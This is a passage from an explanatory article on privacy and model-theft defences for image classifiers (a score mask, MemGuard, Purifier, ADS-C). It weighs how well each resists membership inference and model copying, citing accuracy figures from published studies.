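- The full sets of scores for training items cluster more tightly. The mask hides this, except for the part that shows in the label and the top score.
- The classifier labels training items correctly more often. The mask doesn't change the labels.

The mask therefore removes only part of one of the three signals. There appears to be no published test of the mask against membership inference, so how much this helps is unknown.

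The third signal alone may be weak. Bakos and colleagues' ResNet18 was right on 99.61% of its training pictures and 97.03% of its test pictures. Given equal numbers of each, an attacker who knew the correct labels and guessed "in the training data" when, and only when, the classifier was right would be correct 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The attacker would do better against a classifier that had memorised more of its training data.

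An earlier defence, MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues, alters scores to fool the classifier an attacker uses for membership inference. The defender trains their own membership classifier and looks for a small change to the scores that reduces it to random guessing. Such a change often fools other membership classifiers too. MemGuard then applies the change with a probability chosen to keep the expected ℓ1 distortion within a set limit. In Jia and colleagues' tests on three datasets, the attacks became less accurate as this limit increased.

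MemGuard never changes the label, so it can't affect an attacker who uses only labels. Yang and colleagues report that label-only attacks broke even the defences that removed the scores. The same attacks must work against the mask, because an attacker can ignore the scores.

Yang and colleagues' own defence, Purifier, addresses all three signals. It rewrites the scores to resemble those of items outside the training data, and deliberately mislabels enough training items to make the classifier no more accurate on training data than on new data. For the ResNet18 above, that would mean mislabelling about 2.6% of the training pictures. In one of their tests, Purifier cut the accuracy of a membership attack from 70.4% to 51.7%.

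The mask may work better against another attack the paper considers, in which the attacker tries to reconstruct a picture from its scores, but this too is untested. A full set of scores can contain many details about a face, for example, while a label and a single number contain very few.

### Does the mask stop people from copying the classifier?

An attacker copies a classifier by submitting many pictures to it and training a new network, called the student, to return the same scores.

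The hidden scores matter more for training a student than for an untargeted attack. An attacker trying to push a photo away from "cat" mainly needs the cat score, but a student has to learn how the classifier scores every class. The true scores for the cat photo, for example, show that it looks far more like a dog than a truck. Researchers call this information "dark knowledge". Ullah and Khojasteh cite earlier work in which destroying it removed most of the benefit of training on scores.

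The mask completely removes the differences among the scores below the top one, and averaging can't restore them. A student model trained on many masked replies would tend towards the right top score and equal scores for every other class.

How much this hurts the attacker depends on how useful the hidden scores were. Ullah and Khojasteh trained copies on one reply for each of 50,000 pictures (100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and repeated each test with three random seeds. The table gives the accuracy of the original classifiers and the copies.

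| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 92.7% | 80.1% |
| Copy trained on the true scores | 47.3% | 81.4% | 47.8% |
| Copy trained on labels alone | 47.0% | 81.6% | – |
| Copy trained on scores altered by ADS-C | 30.0% | 51.8% | 34.5% |

The true scores were hardly more useful than the labels for training the students. The original models were so confident that they gave the other classes scores of almost zero, and the students learned little from these. On these figures, the attacker would lose almost nothing to the mask.

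But an attacker can make the small scores more visible by softening them, which means dividing the logits by a number such as 4 before applying softmax. For the cat photo, this turns 0.90, 0.08 and 0.0025 into 0.30, 0.16 and 0.07. When Ullah and Khojasteh had the service return softened scores, the CIFAR-100 student improved by 4.7 points, to about 52%. The Tiny-ImageNet student gained 1.6 points, and the CIFAR-10 student lost 1.0.

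An attacker who receives the true scores with enough decimal places can take their logarithms, divide by 4 and get the same result as if the service had softened them. Under the mask, the attacker would only be softening random numbers. The mask could therefore deny a copier of the CIFAR-100 classifier about five points of accuracy, a real but modest benefit. Returning only the top score would do the same.

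ADS-C tries to make the scores actively harmful to the student:

1. The service keeps a small network that stands in for the attacker's student.
2. For every picture, it estimates which classes' scores would do this network the most harm if they were higher.
3. It raises those scores as far as it can without changing the label.

The copies trained on these scores were 13 to 30 points less accurate than those trained on the true ones. But the mask also hides the classifier's true confidence from honest users, even though it keeps the same class on top. In one example, the classifier was 92% sure that a picture showed a dog, and ADS-C raised the other scores until "dog" was only just ahead.

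An attacker can avoid the harm by ignoring the scores and training on the labels. Copies trained this way reach 47.0% and 81.6% accuracy (third row of the table), about the same as copies trained on the true scores. Ullah and Khojasteh confirm that ADS-C doesn't affect such an attacker. The mask has the same limit, as does every other defence that always returns the correct label. The attacker can then use the copy as the substitute model in a transfer attack, which the mask can't disturb either.
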